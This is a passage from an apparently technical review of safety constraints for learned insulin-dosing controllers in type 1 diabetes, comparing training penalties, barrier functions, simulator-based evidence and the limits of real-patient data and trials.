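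Baldisseri and colleagues instead apply their day and night limits during training. They train one network with an adjustable penalty for exceeding the insulin-on-board limit, which is meant to keep the average excess small. On one virtual adult, this network stayed within both limits and glucose never fell below 70 mg/dL, whereas with an ordinary network it was below 70 for 6.4% of the time. Over ten adults, the network reduced the time below 90 from 15.6% to 7.5%. The penalty doesn't block individual doses, however, so a hard cap would still be useful for a patient the network wasn't trained on.

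Another of their networks trains with a barrier function that keeps glucose between 90 and 140 mg/dL, checked one step ahead. Each step lasts one minute, and a new dose barely affects glucose in that time, so the check has the same weakness as the basic barrier filter on a car with dead time. The network did well on the same virtual adult, with no time below 70 mg/dL, but it also learned from long-term rewards, which probably explain most of its cautious dosing.

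*Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026) claims a formal safety guarantee for a controller that uses no learning and needs only the patient's basal glucose level, with no forecast or model of the individual. Any such guarantee must restrict the patient's starting state, because a controller that can only add insulin can't counteract an excess already in the body.

### Simulated patients and real ones

Serafini and colleagues report that the ARG controller, with its limit on insulin on board, went through clinical trials in Argentina. Those trials didn't include the agent that adjusts the limit. The evidence for the forecast shield, TSODE and the networks by Baldisseri and colleagues comes entirely from simulators derived from the same model of type 1 diabetes, developed at the universities of Virginia and Padua. American regulators accept versions of this model for testing insulin controllers before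 human trials.

Some conditions in the simulations make the task easier. In the benchmark by Kwon and colleagues, the network receives the time and size of the next scheduled meal, and the typical error in carbohydrate estimates is 10%. They warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts.

Recorded data from real people avoid some of these simplifications, but they can't show what would have happened with different doses. Taku and colleagues trained a network on eight weeks of data from 12 people with type 1 diabetes, with safety included only in the reward. They report a mean glucose of 80 mg/dL and 64% of the time in range (70–180 mg/dL). If both figures describe the same readings, the in-range readings contribute at least $0.64 \times 70 = 45$ mg/dL to the mean, so at most 20% of readings can be above 180 and at least 16% must be below 70. Some of these low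 readings may be sensor errors, since the data contain many values near zero, but the result is not evidence that the dosing was safe.

At least one randomised trial has tested learned dosing, a study by Wu and colleagues of learning-based meal boluses in adults with type 2 diabetes, which *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) cites. Most of these adults still produce some insulin, and their bodies can reduce it when glucose falls. People with type 1 diabetes lack this protection, so a trial in type 2 diabetes provides little evidence about how much insulin on board is safe for them.
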